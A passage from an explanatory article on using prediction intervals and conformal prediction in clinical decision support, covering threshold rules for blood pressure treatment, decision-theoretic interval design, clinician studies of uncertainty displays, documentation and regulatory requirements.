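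The time saved depends on which scan is used for comparison. The slowest setting was fourfold acceleration, and calibrated knee scans stopped at an average acceleration of 4.35, so they saved at most 8% of the time of a fixed fourfold scan. Widening the intervals to reach the full 90% coverage would have reduced the saving further. Fischer and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is prediction accuracy, as it was for cuffless blood pressure. A developer could also train a quantile network to predict cartilage volume directly, so that there is again only one outcome per patient.

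Radiologists often take several measurements from one scan, and giving each its own 90% interval does not guarantee a 90% chance that all the intervals contain their true values. With five independent intervals, the chance is 59%. *Minimax Multi-Target Conformal Prediction with Applications to Imaging Inverse Problems* (2025) develops methods for covering several measurements jointly. In its test on MRI at eightfold acceleration, an existing joint method covered all the targets 93% of the time when the goal was 90%, and 79% when the goal was 70%, so its intervals were wider than necessary.

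## Acting on an interval in clinical decision support

The main argument for putting intervals into clinical software is safety. Banerji, Chakraborti and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical AI tools must convey predictive uncertainty for each individual patient*, point out that developers usually optimize a model's accuracy across a population. Such a model is little help to a clinician whose patient asks how certain a prediction is.

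For a patient with a headache, for example, a conformal method gives a list of diagnoses that should contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%, instead of a single diagnosis. A long list means the clinician needs more information, while a short one supports going ahead. Developers can also give serious conditions extra weight so that they appear on the list even when unlikely.

Intervals for measurements could help in similar ways. A very wide interval shows that a prediction is unreliable before anyone acts on it. The upper bound is a plausible worst value, such as 158 mmHg for the patient whose point prediction is 132. An interval that includes a treatment threshold is a reason to measure again. Chua and colleagues argue that users need to know the confidence in each prediction to prevent unsafe failures.

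These articles argue for intervals but do not test whether they prevent harm. Banerji and colleagues also say that conformal methods give a rigorous assessment of uncertainty for each individual. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites their article as an example of a misinterpretation that occasionally appears in applied work, because the guarantee applies only on average across patients. Coverage can be much lower in a subgroup, and its members' intervals may look reassuringly narrow.

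### A rule for treatment thresholds

Suppose a clinic treats patients whose blood pressure is 140 mmHg or higher. A simple rule for using a 90% interval is:

- If the whole interval is below 140, leave the patient untreated.
- If the whole interval is at or above 140, treat.
- If the interval straddles 140, repeat the measurement or refer the patient.

The clinic leaves the patient with the interval 128 to 136 untreated and takes another measurement from the patient with the interval 108 to 158. If the predicted quantiles are correct for every patient, anyone the clinic leaves untreated has at most a 5% chance of a reading at or above 140, and anyone it treats has at most a 5% chance of a reading below 140.

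The cost of this protection is the number of patients whose decision the clinic has to defer. Take 1,000 patients whose next readings are normally distributed with a mean of 130 and a standard deviation of 20 mmHg, so that about 309 of them will have a reading of 140 or more. If the intervals are correct and equally wide for everyone, the rule gives:

| Width of 90% interval | Left untreated | Deferred | Treated |
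|---|---|---|---|
| 8 mmHg | 619 | 141 | 240 |
| 20 mmHg | 500 | 353 | 147 |
| 26 mmHg | 435 | 460 | 105 |
| 50 mmHg | 124 | 872 | 4 |
| 59 mmHg | 14 | 986 | 0 |

A device that just meets the accuracy standard for blood pressure monitors has an interval 26 mmHg wide, and at that width the clinic would have to measure nearly half of the patients again. The interval for the wrist sensor of Shen and colleagues was an estimated 59 mmHg wide, so the clinic would have to measure practically everyone again and the model would save almost no work.

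Measuring again makes sense near a threshold. *Within‐Visit Blood Pressure Variability and Protocol‐Dependent Hypertension Screening Classification* (Mamun, Rashid and colleagues, 2026) compared the first blood pressure reading with the average of the next two in 9,275 adults in Bangladesh, using a threshold of 140 mmHg systolic or 90 mmHg diastolic. The later average fell below the threshold for 46% of people whose first reading was less than 5 mmHg above it, but for only 0.4% of those whose first reading was at least 20 mmHg above it. Some of this is regression to the mean, since many people with a high first reading had one by chance, which is also why a second reading is useful.

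Clinics already follow a version of this rule without a prediction model. According to *Reliability and device objectivity in oscillatory blood pressure measurement* (2026), hypertension guidelines recommend repeated readings and, where feasible, confirmation at home or with a portable monitor before treatment decisions. *Simplified hypertension screening approaches with low misclassification and high efficiency* (2021) examined a rule that repeats the measurement only if the first reading is at least 130/80. The rule required a second reading for 34% of people in a US data set, 54% in one from Nepal and 60% in one from India, and missed 4% to 8% of hypertension cases. Raising the cutoff reduced the number of repeats but missed more cases. An interval would have to improve on this trade-off to justify the extra software.

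#### The cost of deferring

Deferring is itself a decision, with drawbacks such as added staff time, delay and anxiety. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, therefore treats abstention as an available action and assigns it a value like any other.

Suppose a repeat measurement has a loss of 1 and always leads to the right decision, while wrongly treating or wrongly not treating has a loss of 20. If p is the probability that the reading will be 140 or more, the expected loss is 20p without treatment and 20(1 − p) with it. Repeating the measurement has the lowest expected loss when both exceed 1, which means that p is between 5% and 95%. The patients in this range are exactly those whose 90% interval contains the threshold.

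If an error were only four times as bad as a repeat, the clinic should defer only when p is between 25% and 75%, which matches a 50% interval. The usual choice of 90% implies a judgement about how much worse an error is than a repeat, even if nobody made it deliberately.

Repeating the measurement helps if the first one was faulty or the network lacked information about the patient. But if the patient's blood pressure varies widely from day to day, the next interval may be just as wide. The clinic therefore needs a limit on repeats and a rule for what to do next, such as basing the decision on the average of several home readings.

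### When one quantile is the best decision

Some decisions require choosing an amount instead of choosing between actions. If each unit too low costs a and each unit too high costs b, the choice with the lowest expected cost is the quantile at:

τ = a / (a + b)

This follows from the earlier derivation for the quantile loss, with a and b in place of τ and 1 − τ. Training a network at this τ therefore minimizes the user's costs.

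Suppose a ward reserves a bed for each patient in advance, and each day of stay beyond the reservation costs nine times as much as each reserved day that goes unused. Then τ = 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. If lengths of stay follow the exponential distribution with a mean of 5 days from the earlier example, the average costs, in units of one unused day, are:

| Days reserved | Average cost |
|---|---|
| 3.5 (median) | 23.5 |
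| 5.0 (mean) | 18.4 |
| 11.5 (0.9 quantile) | 11.5 |
| 15.0 (0.95 quantile) | 12.5 |

The mean or median is the most accurate prediction in the usual sense, but it is a poor basis for this decision because underestimates do more harm than overestimates. The upper bound of a 90% interval is the 0.95 quantile, which suits a ward where an underestimate is 19 times as harmful as an overestimate of the same size. A ward where it is 9 times as harmful should train an output at the 0.9 quantile instead.

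*Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) describes the same calculation for someone who pays C for each unit of protection and loses L for each unit left unprotected. The best quantile to use is the one at level 1 − C/L. The paper gives the example of electricity system operators deciding how much reserve to hold.

Gneiting (2009) argues in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that forecasters need to know in advance either the loss function or which quantity to predict. In his simulation of a volatile asset price, a forecaster who always predicted 0.05 had a lower average absolute error (0.96) than one who knew the true mean each day (0.97). This happened because the median minimizes expected absolute error, and the median was far below the mean. A hospital could likewise choose the worse model if it compares models on a measure unrelated to the consequences of errors.

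#### When clinical costs break the assumption

Gneiting shows that the quantile remains the best choice when losses are linear only after an increasing transformation of the original units, such as a logarithm, but other departures from linearity matter more.

Costs can grow faster than the error, so that being two days short is more than twice as bad as being one day short. If costs grow with the square of the error, the best choice is an expectile, as *Statistical and Economic Evaluation of Time Series Models for Forecasting Arrivals* (2018) explains. An expectile weights the average distances of outcomes above and below it by the two costs and balances them, whereas a quantile balances only how many outcomes lie on each side. In the bed example, with squared costs in the ratio 9 to 1, the best reservation is 10.2 days instead of 11.5.

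**Harm that jumps at a threshold.** A missed case of hypertension may do about the same harm whether the reading is 142 or 150. Suppose it does nine times as much harm as needless treatment, and the measurement cannot be repeated. Treatment then has less expected harm whenever the chance of a reading at or above 140 exceeds 10%, that is, when the 0.9 quantile is above 140. For the patient with the interval 108 to 158, this quantile is about 152, so the clinic should treat. If the two harms were equal, the clinic should use the median, which is below 140, and leave the same patient untreated.

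*Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) notes that a probability threshold of one half makes sense if the two treatment errors are equally harmful and the model is correct. Guidelines for preventive breast cancer treatment use other thresholds but do not vary them with age or other illnesses. The paper calls this curious because both may change the harm from each error. A frail patient who is likely to fall if treatment lowers their blood pressure too far needs a different quantile level τ from a healthy patient. This requires a network that predicts many levels instead of a single fixed one.

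### The objection that coverage does not determine a decision

Hullman and colleagues argue that a coverage guarantee does not determine the best decision. A clinician who wants to minimize average loss can use a calibrated probability for each outcome to calculate the expected loss of every action, then choose the action with the lowest. The clinician cannot do this calculation with a prediction set, because it does not show which of its members are more likely.

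Their paper concerns lists of possible labels, but the objection applies to intervals too. Suppose a clinician knows only that 5% of similar patients have readings below 108 and 5% have readings above 158. The chance of a reading at or above 140 could then be anywhere from 5% to 95%, depending on where the other 90% lie. The earlier figure of about three in ten came from assuming a bell-shaped spread, which the interval does not establish.

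People can use the same set in different ways. Hullman and colleagues describe users who form their own judgement and then check whether it is in the set, others who consider only its members, and others who might treat every member as equally likely. They cite interviews in which clinicians described using sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous, or to identify patients who should stay in hospital. Since these strategies can lead to different decisions, coverage alone is not enough to predict how much a set will help.

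Clinicians often have information that the model lacks. If a patient mentions having stopped their tablets last week, but the network has no input for this, the interval describes a mixture of patients who did and did not stop. It may have correct coverage given the network's inputs and still be too low for this patient. Training on more patients with the same input variables would not help.

The measured benefits of prediction sets have also been small. Hullman and colleagues cite an image-labelling experiment in which sets had their largest advantage on images unlike the training data. On those images, people were only 4 percentage points more accurate with sets than with a list of the model's top guesses and their scores.

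Part of this objection is easy to answer for quantile networks, because they can predict more than two levels. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018) treats the whole distribution as the forecast, and choosing a single number from it as a decision based on costs. With a fine grid of quantiles, the software can show the approximate chance of crossing 140 next to the interval. That chance needs its own calibration check, because the interval can have correct coverage even when the chance is poorly calibrated.

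### Intervals designed around the decision

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, proposed an answer a month before Hullman and colleagues published their criticism. They consider a cautious decision-maker who prefers a guarantee that holds with high probability to the best average result. For this person, the best rule is to choose the action whose worst outcome in the prediction set is least bad.

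The guarantee follows from coverage. When the set contains the true outcome, the chosen action cannot turn out worse than its worst case within the set. A 90% set contains the true outcome at least 90% of the time, so this bound holds at least that often.

Suppose a missed case has a loss of 9, needless treatment a loss of 1 and a repeat measurement a loss of 0.5. If the interval straddles 140, the worst-case loss is 9 for leaving the patient untreated, 1 for treating and 0.5 for repeating, so the cautious rule is to repeat the measurement. If the interval lies entirely on one side of 140, the matching action has a worst-case loss of zero. The threshold rule above therefore selects the same action as the cautious rule, as long as a repeat has a smaller loss than either error.

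Kiyani and colleagues also choose the set to suit the decision. If a patient has a 7% chance of a reading at or above 140, the standard 90% interval straddles that threshold, because it leaves out only the top 5% of outcomes. But the set of all readings below 140 has 93% coverage, which meets the 90% requirement, and every reading in it supports leaving the patient untreated. Using this set avoids an unnecessary repeat measurement.

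#### Accounting for outcomes outside the set

The cautious rule ignores whatever happens in the remaining 10% of cases, which could include the most harmful errors. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, instead minimize the largest average cost that is compatible with the coverage. For each action, this is:

worst cost inside + α × (worst cost outside − worst cost inside)

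The second term applies only if the worst cost outside the interval is higher than the worst cost inside it. With the same costs as before and a 90% interval of 110 to 138 mmHg, leaving the patient untreated costs 0 + 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, compared with 0.5 for a repeat measurement. The clinic should therefore measure again, even though the whole interval is below 140 mmHg. If the developer has calibrated each end separately and at most 5% of outcomes lie above the interval, the cost of leaving the patient untreated falls to 0.45, the lowest of the options. Controlling the two ends separately is therefore useful when one error is much worse than the other. The calculation assumes that the coverage holds for this patient, which calibration does not guarantee.

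Wang and Dobriban tested their method on chest X-rays from four groups: normal, pneumonia, COVID-19 and lung opacity. The possible actions were no action, antibiotics, quarantine and additional testing. With the original penalties, their method made fewer critical mistakes than Kiyani and colleagues' method but had a slightly higher average penalty. When they multiplied the penalties for severe errors by ten, their method almost eliminated critical mistakes, while the cautious rule's average penalty became much larger at higher values of α.

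Choosing the action with the lowest expected cost under the model's calibrated probabilities did well on average cost in both tests. With the original costs, this rule had the lowest average cost of all but made many more critical mistakes. This fits Simeone's conclusion that someone who cares about average results needs the whole distribution, while someone who wants protection against bad outcomes can use a suitable prediction set. The tests used an invented table of costs and involved no clinicians, so they don't show how the rules would affect decisions in practice.

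#### Coverage among the patients who receive each action

Even a good rule can fail if errors are concentrated among patients who receive the same action. With intervals 26 mmHg wide, the clinic in the example leaves 435 of 1,000 patients untreated. Marginal coverage of 90% allows 100 outcomes to fall outside their intervals, and 80 of these could belong to untreated patients, or 18% of that group. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) addresses this by requiring coverage to hold separately for the cases that receive each action. A clinic can check this in its own records by calculating coverage separately for treated, untreated and deferred patients.

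Decisions can also change the outcome. A patient whose predicted pressure is 155 may have a reading of 130 because the clinic started treatment, and this would count as a miss even if the prediction for an untreated patient was right. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) considers several guarantees, including coverage of the outcome under every possible action and coverage of only the outcome of the chosen action. It finds that the second is the right basis for choosing actions. A clinic's network should therefore predict pressure with and without treatment, which requires data that can separate the effect of treatment from the reasons doctors prescribed it.

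### Withholding unreliable predictions

Another way to use uncertainty is to hide predictions that are likely to be wrong and leave those decisions to the clinician. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, tested this with 259 clinicians who assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, the clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were each contributing to the respiratory failure, and chose treatments.

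Each clinician saw three cases without AI and then six with it. At random, 125 clinicians saw every prediction, while 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the unreliable ones. The researchers had picked these 28 predictions by hand, knowing the correct diagnoses, and the model was right on only about 10% of them. For the conditions that these predictions concerned, the results were:

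| Result | No AI | Inaccurate AI shown | Inaccurate AI withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 64% | 53% | 58% |
| False positive diagnoses | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Missed diagnoses | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Withholding the bad predictions restored most of the lost diagnostic accuracy, but it changed the kinds of errors clinicians made. Compared with working without AI, they gave fewer false diagnoses but missed more real ones. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46% (the relative "18% increase" in the paper's abstract), which was not statistically significant. Missed treatments rose by a relative 35%, which was significant.

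Clinicians may have taken the model's deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had to show that they understood the message. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the predictions still shown drew attention away from the hidden ones. Clinicians rated cases as slightly harder when the model deferred, which may have changed how they reasoned. The cases without AI always came first, so practice or fatigue could also have contributed to the differences.

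The study is only indirect evidence about prediction intervals, because the tasks were diagnosis and treatment and nobody had to read an interval. The researchers also knew the correct answers when they chose which predictions to hide. Software that relied on interval width would choose less accurately, so it would show some bad predictions and withhold some good ones.

The change in errors matters for any system that defers, because accuracy counts missed and false diagnoses equally. Suppose half of the conditions were present and a missed diagnosis were nine times as harmful as a false one. At the rates in the table, withholding the inaccurate predictions would then cause about 15% more harm than using no AI, and only 1% less than showing them. These figures are uncertain because the difference in missed diagnoses could be due to chance, but a trial of a deferring system should measure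 the two kinds of error separately.

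## Presenting and documenting intervals for clinicians

An interval can improve a decision only if the clinician reads it correctly. Few experiments have tested whether health professionals read intervals correctly. Two studies showed them intervals, one around a forecast and one around a probability. Others tested different displays of uncertainty, such as histograms, so they provide only indirect evidence about intervals.

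### Experiments with intervals

Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested a tool that forecasts how much care a hospital ward will need, and how many staff will be absent, over the next 30 days. The 16 participants all worked at one hospital. Twelve were ward managers or assistant managers, who draw up shift plans, and four were nurses.

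Each participant used three versions of the tool. The first showed only a forecast line. The second added a shaded 95% prediction interval and a button explaining that a wider band means a less certain forecast. The third also compared the previous month's forecasts with what happened. The researchers made the intervals by hand to suit the tasks, so the study tested how people read intervals, not whether a model's intervals were accurate.

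The scores below combine the share of chosen days that were right with the share of right days that participants chose. A perfect score is 1:

| Question | Line only | With interval | With interval and past forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which days need action? | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| When is care demand lowest? | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| When are absences highest? | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| When is the demand forecast least uncertain? | not asked | 0.38 | 0.28 |
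| When is the absence forecast most uncertain? | not asked | 0.31 | 0.50 |

Participants could read the forecasts but not their uncertainty. Many looked for the day when the band reached its highest or lowest point instead of the day when it was widest or narrowest, and some still did so after reading the explanation. Past forecasts may have helped with the last question, where participants found 75% of the correct days, compared with 44% before. But the version with past forecasts always came last, so practice could also explain the improvement, and scores on the other uncertainty question were lower.

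The interval also lowered participants' average confidence in their decisions from 5.0 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale, or to 4.4 when they also saw the past forecasts. This is not necessarily harmful, because people should be less confident when a forecast is uncertain. Participants identified the days that needed action about equally well with and without the interval. Several questioned what they should do with the information, and one suggested planning extra staff for days when the absence forecast was very uncertain.

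An interval for one patient may be easier to read, because a single bar has no peak or trough to confuse with its width, but the study did not test this. A glucose forecast drawn as a band over several hours would have the same problem as the staffing forecast.

The second study, *Clinician-in-the-Loop Smart Home System to Detect Urinary Tract Infection Flare-Ups* (Ugwu, Fritz and colleagues, 2025), used motion and door sensors in eight homes to estimate the probability each day that an older resident had a urinary tract infection. Forty-two nurses then rated three kinds of plot on six statements, such as whether the plot was clear and whether they could trust it. The first plot showed only the probability, the second added a "naive" interval of one standard deviation either side, and the third showed an interval from a form of conformal calibration. The nurses gave the first mixed ratings,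 the second mostly negative ones and the third mostly positive ones.

This result may reflect nurses' preference for narrow intervals rather than calibrated ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the naive intervals had an average width of 0.60 and the conformal ones 0.20. Nurses can see an interval's width but not its coverage, and one wrote that a smaller range would make them more inclined to use the tool for diagnosis.

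The narrow intervals probably did not have their intended 90% coverage either. The method represents "no infection" as 0.25 and "infection" as 0.75, and centres each interval on the value for the predicted class. An interval of average width around 0.75 runs from about 0.65 to 0.85, so it contains the true value only if the predicted class is right. The model classified about 70% of days correctly, which implies coverage of about 70%. The nurses may therefore have preferred intervals that were too narrow, so a hospital should not treat favourable ratings as evidence that intervals are accurate.

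### Experiments with other displays of uncertainty

The largest experiments involved members of the public. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) tested 445 people, who each made 40 judgements, such as whether a student would pass a course. One group worked without AI, another saw a model's prediction, and a third also saw how uncertain the prediction was. Seeing the prediction improved accuracy considerably. Seeing the uncertainty as well improved it slightly more, although the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049). Only 7 of the 148 people who saw the uncertainty were more accurate than the model, compared with 2 of the 150 who saw the prediction alone.

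A second experiment, with 600 people, compared four displays of uncertainty, which showed either a single probability or a distribution of probabilities, drawn with either a needle or dots. None of these choices made a significant difference to accuracy. The needle with a distribution is the closest of the four to an interval because it showed a plain range.

Results in clinical use may be less favourable. The researchers checked the uncertainty estimates against the right answers before showing them to participants, which a hospital cannot do for a new patient. Participants also learned after each judgement whether they had been right, so they could learn how much to trust the display, whereas a clinician may wait months for the outcome or never see it.

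#### Pharmacists checking prescriptions

Lester, Rowell and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 30 US pharmacists in 2023 (*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*). The pharmacists compared photographs of filled prescriptions with reference images to decide whether to accept or reject each prescription. Each pharmacist checked 100 prescriptions with AI and 100 without. For half the pharmacists, the AI showed only whether features such as colour and shape matched. The other half also saw a histogram of the probabilities that the network gave to possible drugs.

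Of the 100 prescriptions checked with AI, 24 contained the wrong drug. The researchers deliberately chose cases in which the AI made many more mistakes than usual. The shares of correct decisions were:

| Prescription and AI advice | Cases per pharmacist | No AI | AI only | AI with histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug, AI advises rejecting | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug, AI advises accepting | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
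| Right drug, AI advises accepting | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug, AI advises rejecting | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

The paper concludes that the histogram protected pharmacists against bad advice to accept the wrong drug. But each pharmacist saw only two such cases, so chance could easily explain the difference between 76.7% (23 of 30 decisions correct) and 83.3% (25 of 30).

The histogram's clearer effect was to make pharmacists more cautious. Those who saw it caught 95% of wrong drugs, compared with 91% for those who had the AI without the histogram, but they also rejected 7.6% of correct prescriptions instead of 4.6%. Their overall accuracy was therefore slightly lower, at 93.1% compared with 94.2%. Both groups were more accurate than pharmacists without AI, who scored 91.3%.

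The downside of this caution depends on how common errors are. Suppose 15 of every 1,000 prescriptions contained the wrong drug and the AI's advice were always right. At the rates in the table, the histogram would help pharmacists catch about 0.6 more wrong drugs per 1,000 prescriptions but also lead them to reject about 50 more correct ones. Pharmacists might behave differently when errors are this rare, so a pharmacy would need to measure both effects in normal work.

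Pharmacists with the histogram also decided 0.3 to 1.9 seconds faster than those with the AI alone. They were about seven years younger on average, which may explain some of the difference.

#### Trust and background information

In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians made 270 assessments of the outlines that a network drew on spinal MRI scans. With an uncertainty display, they gave the outlines higher trust scores (3.8 instead of 3.2 out of 5) and reviewed them faster (39 seconds instead of 45). These changes are improvements only if the outlines deserved the extra trust, and trust scores alone cannot establish that.

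Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, gave 420 US physicians a written case and either a five-sentence or a ten-sentence description of an invented decision-support tool. The longer description added where the developers had built the tool, what data they had used to train it, and how well it performed overall. This extra information did not significantly change the physicians' confidence in their decisions or their opinion of the tool's effectiveness.

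Physicians with previous exposure to AI gave the tool more credit for improving their confidence and the patient's care. This was an association, so training in AI may not have the same effect. The study did not vary how the tool displayed uncertainty, but it suggests that adding general information about a model to the screen will do little by itself.

### Evidence on patient outcomes

None of these studies measured patient outcomes, so none shows that displaying uncertainty improves patients' health. Jabbour and colleagues' study of withheld predictions measured clinicians' decisions, not patient outcomes. The nurse-scheduling and infection studies did not test whether intervals led to better treatment decisions.

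A registered trial, UCSF's *Transforming Clinical Decision Support Systems*, will test decisions more directly. The plan is to give 100 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants eight written cases of chest pain or breathlessness. They will estimate the probability of five diagnoses before and after seeing an AI prediction. Only some predictions will have a 95% confidence interval, and half of all predictions will be deliberately misleading. The trial will also test a display that uses the AI result to update the clinician's own first estimate.

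The trial does not appear to have reported results. It had not yet started recruiting and was due to finish in December 2026, according to Tundra Space's *Integrating AI Predictions With Clinician Expertise*, a copy of the registry entry last updated in March 2026.

Even a positive result would have limited relevance to real models. The researchers plan to set the intervals at about 12 to 15 percentage points either side of accurate predictions and 18 to 23 points either side of misleading ones. Clinicians will therefore see a wider interval for every misleading prediction, whereas a real network can give a narrow interval for a prediction that is badly wrong. The intervals also surround probabilities of diagnoses, so the trial will not test prediction intervals for measurements such as blood pressure.

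### Designing the display

The evidence supports only modest advice, and nobody has tested the exact display below. The main lesson from the nurse-scheduling study is that the software should show clinicians whether the interval affects the decision and what to do next, rather than leave them to work out what its width means.

A good report line for the patient with the wide blood pressure interval would be:

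> The predicted systolic pressure at the next visit is 132 mmHg, and the actual reading will likely be between 108 and 158 mmHg. In tests at this hospital, ranges calculated this way contained the actual reading for about 9 in 10 patients. This range includes the treatment threshold of 140 mmHg, so a repeat measurement is advisable before deciding on treatment.

A misleading version would be:

> Systolic pressure 132.4 mmHg (90% CI 108.2–157.9). AI confidence: 90%. Below treatment threshold.

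The abbreviation "CI" wrongly suggests a confidence interval for an average. "AI confidence: 90%" could lead a clinician to think that the pressure has a 90% chance of being below 140, when the chance is about 70%. The last sentence is true only of the point prediction. The line also omits the time of the predicted reading, so a clinician might mistake the prediction for a current measurement.

The good line describes past performance because conformal calibration does not guarantee 90% coverage for this particular patient. "There is a 90% chance that this patient's reading will be between 108 and 158" would be simpler but overstate the guarantee. The line could also give the chance of a reading at or above 140, if the developer has checked the calibration of that probability.

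#### Numbers and graphics

The range should be in the units clinicians use for the decision, here mmHg, even if the network predicts a logarithm. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a review, reports that health professionals preferred whole-number percentages and simple charts and found decimals confusing. Decimals would also add no useful precision to an interval 50 mmHg wide.

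In interviews for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, six clinicians wanted to know how certain a prediction was, and one of them suggested confidence intervals. Five asked for information they could take in at a glance. A simple plot could show the range as a horizontal bar, with a mark for the prediction and a line at the treatment threshold:

```
Systolic pressure at next visit (mmHg)

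100       120       140       160       180
|---------|---------|---------|---------|
                    |
              [=o=] |                      Patient 1
                    |
    [===========o===|========]             Patient 2
                    |
              treatment threshold
```

Both patients have a prediction of 132, but only the second patient's range crosses the threshold. Every patient's plot should use the same scale. If the software stretched each plot to fill the screen, a range of 8 mmHg could look as wide as one of 50 mmHg.

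More elaborate graphics may not help, since the four displays that Marusich and colleagues compared led to similar accuracy. For forecasts over time, Rollwagen and colleagues suggest using text warnings to mark periods when uncertainty exceeds a set level, with the full interval available on request. They also recommend worked examples, because their written explanation did not prevent mistakes. They proposed these changes after their experiment and have not tested them.

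#### A stated action for wide intervals

Clinicians interviewed for *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* found plots of the predicted distribution effective, but also thought that the software needed to say when not to trust the model. The hospital should therefore agree on an action for each case before it introduces the display. For the blood pressure example, the software could use these messages, the first three of which follow the earlier threshold rule:

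- **The range is entirely below 140:** "The range is below the treatment threshold. Follow the usual schedule."
- **The range includes 140:** "The range includes the treatment threshold. Measure again before deciding."
- **The range is entirely at or above 140:** "The range is at or above the treatment threshold. Review for treatment."
- **The range is too wide to use, or the patient is unlike those in the training data:** "No reliable prediction. This does not mean that the pressure is normal. Measure before deciding."

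The last message is included because clinicians in the study of withheld predictions may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent. The hospital also has to choose the width at which a range becomes too wide. Labelling a wide range only as "high uncertainty" would leave clinicians, like the shift planners, not knowing what to do with the information.

These messages are for clinicians. Riley and colleagues caution that explaining the uncertainty of a risk estimate to patients is difficult and not always appropriate, and they call for research that involves patients.

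#### Testing the display before use

A hospital can test whether its staff understand the display without waiting for a large trial. It could show them several invented patients and ask which prediction is least certain, whether a given patient's reading could be above 140, and what they would do next. At least one patient should have a high but narrow range and another a lower but wider one, so that the test can detect the mistake the shift planners made.

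A small test can reveal a serious problem but cannot rule one out. Even if all 16 staff in a test answered a question correctly, the 95% confidence interval for the share of similar staff who would answer correctly would run from 79% to 100%. The test should also record the decisions staff make, since people can like a display that they misread.

### What the documentation should contain

The screen has room for only a few facts about the model. The hospital also needs a fuller document so that it can decide whether to use the intervals and detect when they are out of date. For the blood pressure network, an invented example might contain:

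| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Systolic pressure at the next visit, 4 to 12 weeks ahead, in mmHg |
| Nominal level | 90%, with at most 5% of readings intended to fall beyond each end |
| Model | Version 2.1, trained on 6,000 patients seen from 2021 to 2024 |
| Calibration patients | 1,000 adults from hospitals A and B, seen from January to June 2025, with one reading each |
| Correction | Lower boundary moved down by 4 mmHg, upper boundary moved up by 6 mmHg |
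| Test patients | 700 other adults from the same hospitals, seen from July to December 2025 |
| Intended use | Deciding whether to repeat a measurement, not starting treatment without one |
| Known failure cases | Patients under 40, a recent change of medication, a new type of monitor |
| Next check | After 200 new outcomes at each hospital, or after any change of monitor |

The developer should also document how they chose the calibration patients. A thousand patients who all returned for follow-up may differ from the clinic's usual patients.

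The document should then give coverage and widths for each site and important patient group, with the sampling error. Continuing the invented example:

| Test patients | Number | Inside the interval | 95% confidence interval for coverage | Above the interval | Median width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 700 | 89.1% | 86.6% to 91.2% | 6.9% | 41 mmHg |
| Hospital A | 500 | 90.4% | 87.5% to 92.7% | 5.2% | 40 mmHg |
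| Hospital B | 200 | 86.0% | 80.5% to 90.1% | 11.0% | 43 mmHg |
| Aged 80 or over | 40 | 82.5% | 68.0% to 91.3% | 10.0% | 52 mmHg |

The overall result looks good, and even hospital B's coverage is just compatible with 90%, but 11% of its readings fell above the interval (95% confidence interval about 7% to 16%) instead of the expected 5%. The hospital should find the cause and probably recalibrate before using the upper boundary to rule out high pressure. The group aged 80 or over is too small to judge, so the document should describe its coverage as uncertain rather than acceptable.

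The list of failure cases should include what the software does in each one. If the software withholds the interval for patients under 40, for example, the document should also give the share of patients affected. If the software cannot detect a recent change of medication, clinicians need to know that they must check for one themselves.

Most of this information does not belong on the main screen, especially since the longer description in Kim and colleagues' study had no clear effect. But one nurse in Ugwu and colleagues' survey asked for evidence of past success, so linking the report line to the coverage table seems worthwhile.

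### Legal duties and reporting guidelines

The European Union's binding Medical Device Regulation (2017/745) requires diagnostic devices and devices with a measuring function to be accurate enough for their purpose, and manufacturers to state the limits of that accuracy. Software that informs treatment decisions can be a medical device under this regulation.

The EU's AI Act (2024/1689) adds duties for high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices. Articles 13 and 15 require the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy and the measures used to assess it. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe performance for particular groups and help users interpret the output. These duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, so manufacturers should check the current date.

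In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. It recommends that manufacturers report performance with confidence intervals and for relevant subgroups. FDA guidance is generally not binding, even in its final form. A final version may have since replaced the draft.

TRIPOD+AI is a guideline for research papers about clinical prediction models. Under its checklist, researchers should report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups. The guideline is not law, but a journal can require it.

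The provisions described here mainly concern how well a model performs across patients, and none of them explicitly requires a prediction interval for each patient. A developer who provides intervals could include the coverage table in the evidence on performance. The documentation should clearly label the table's confidence intervals so that readers don't mistake them for patients' prediction intervals.
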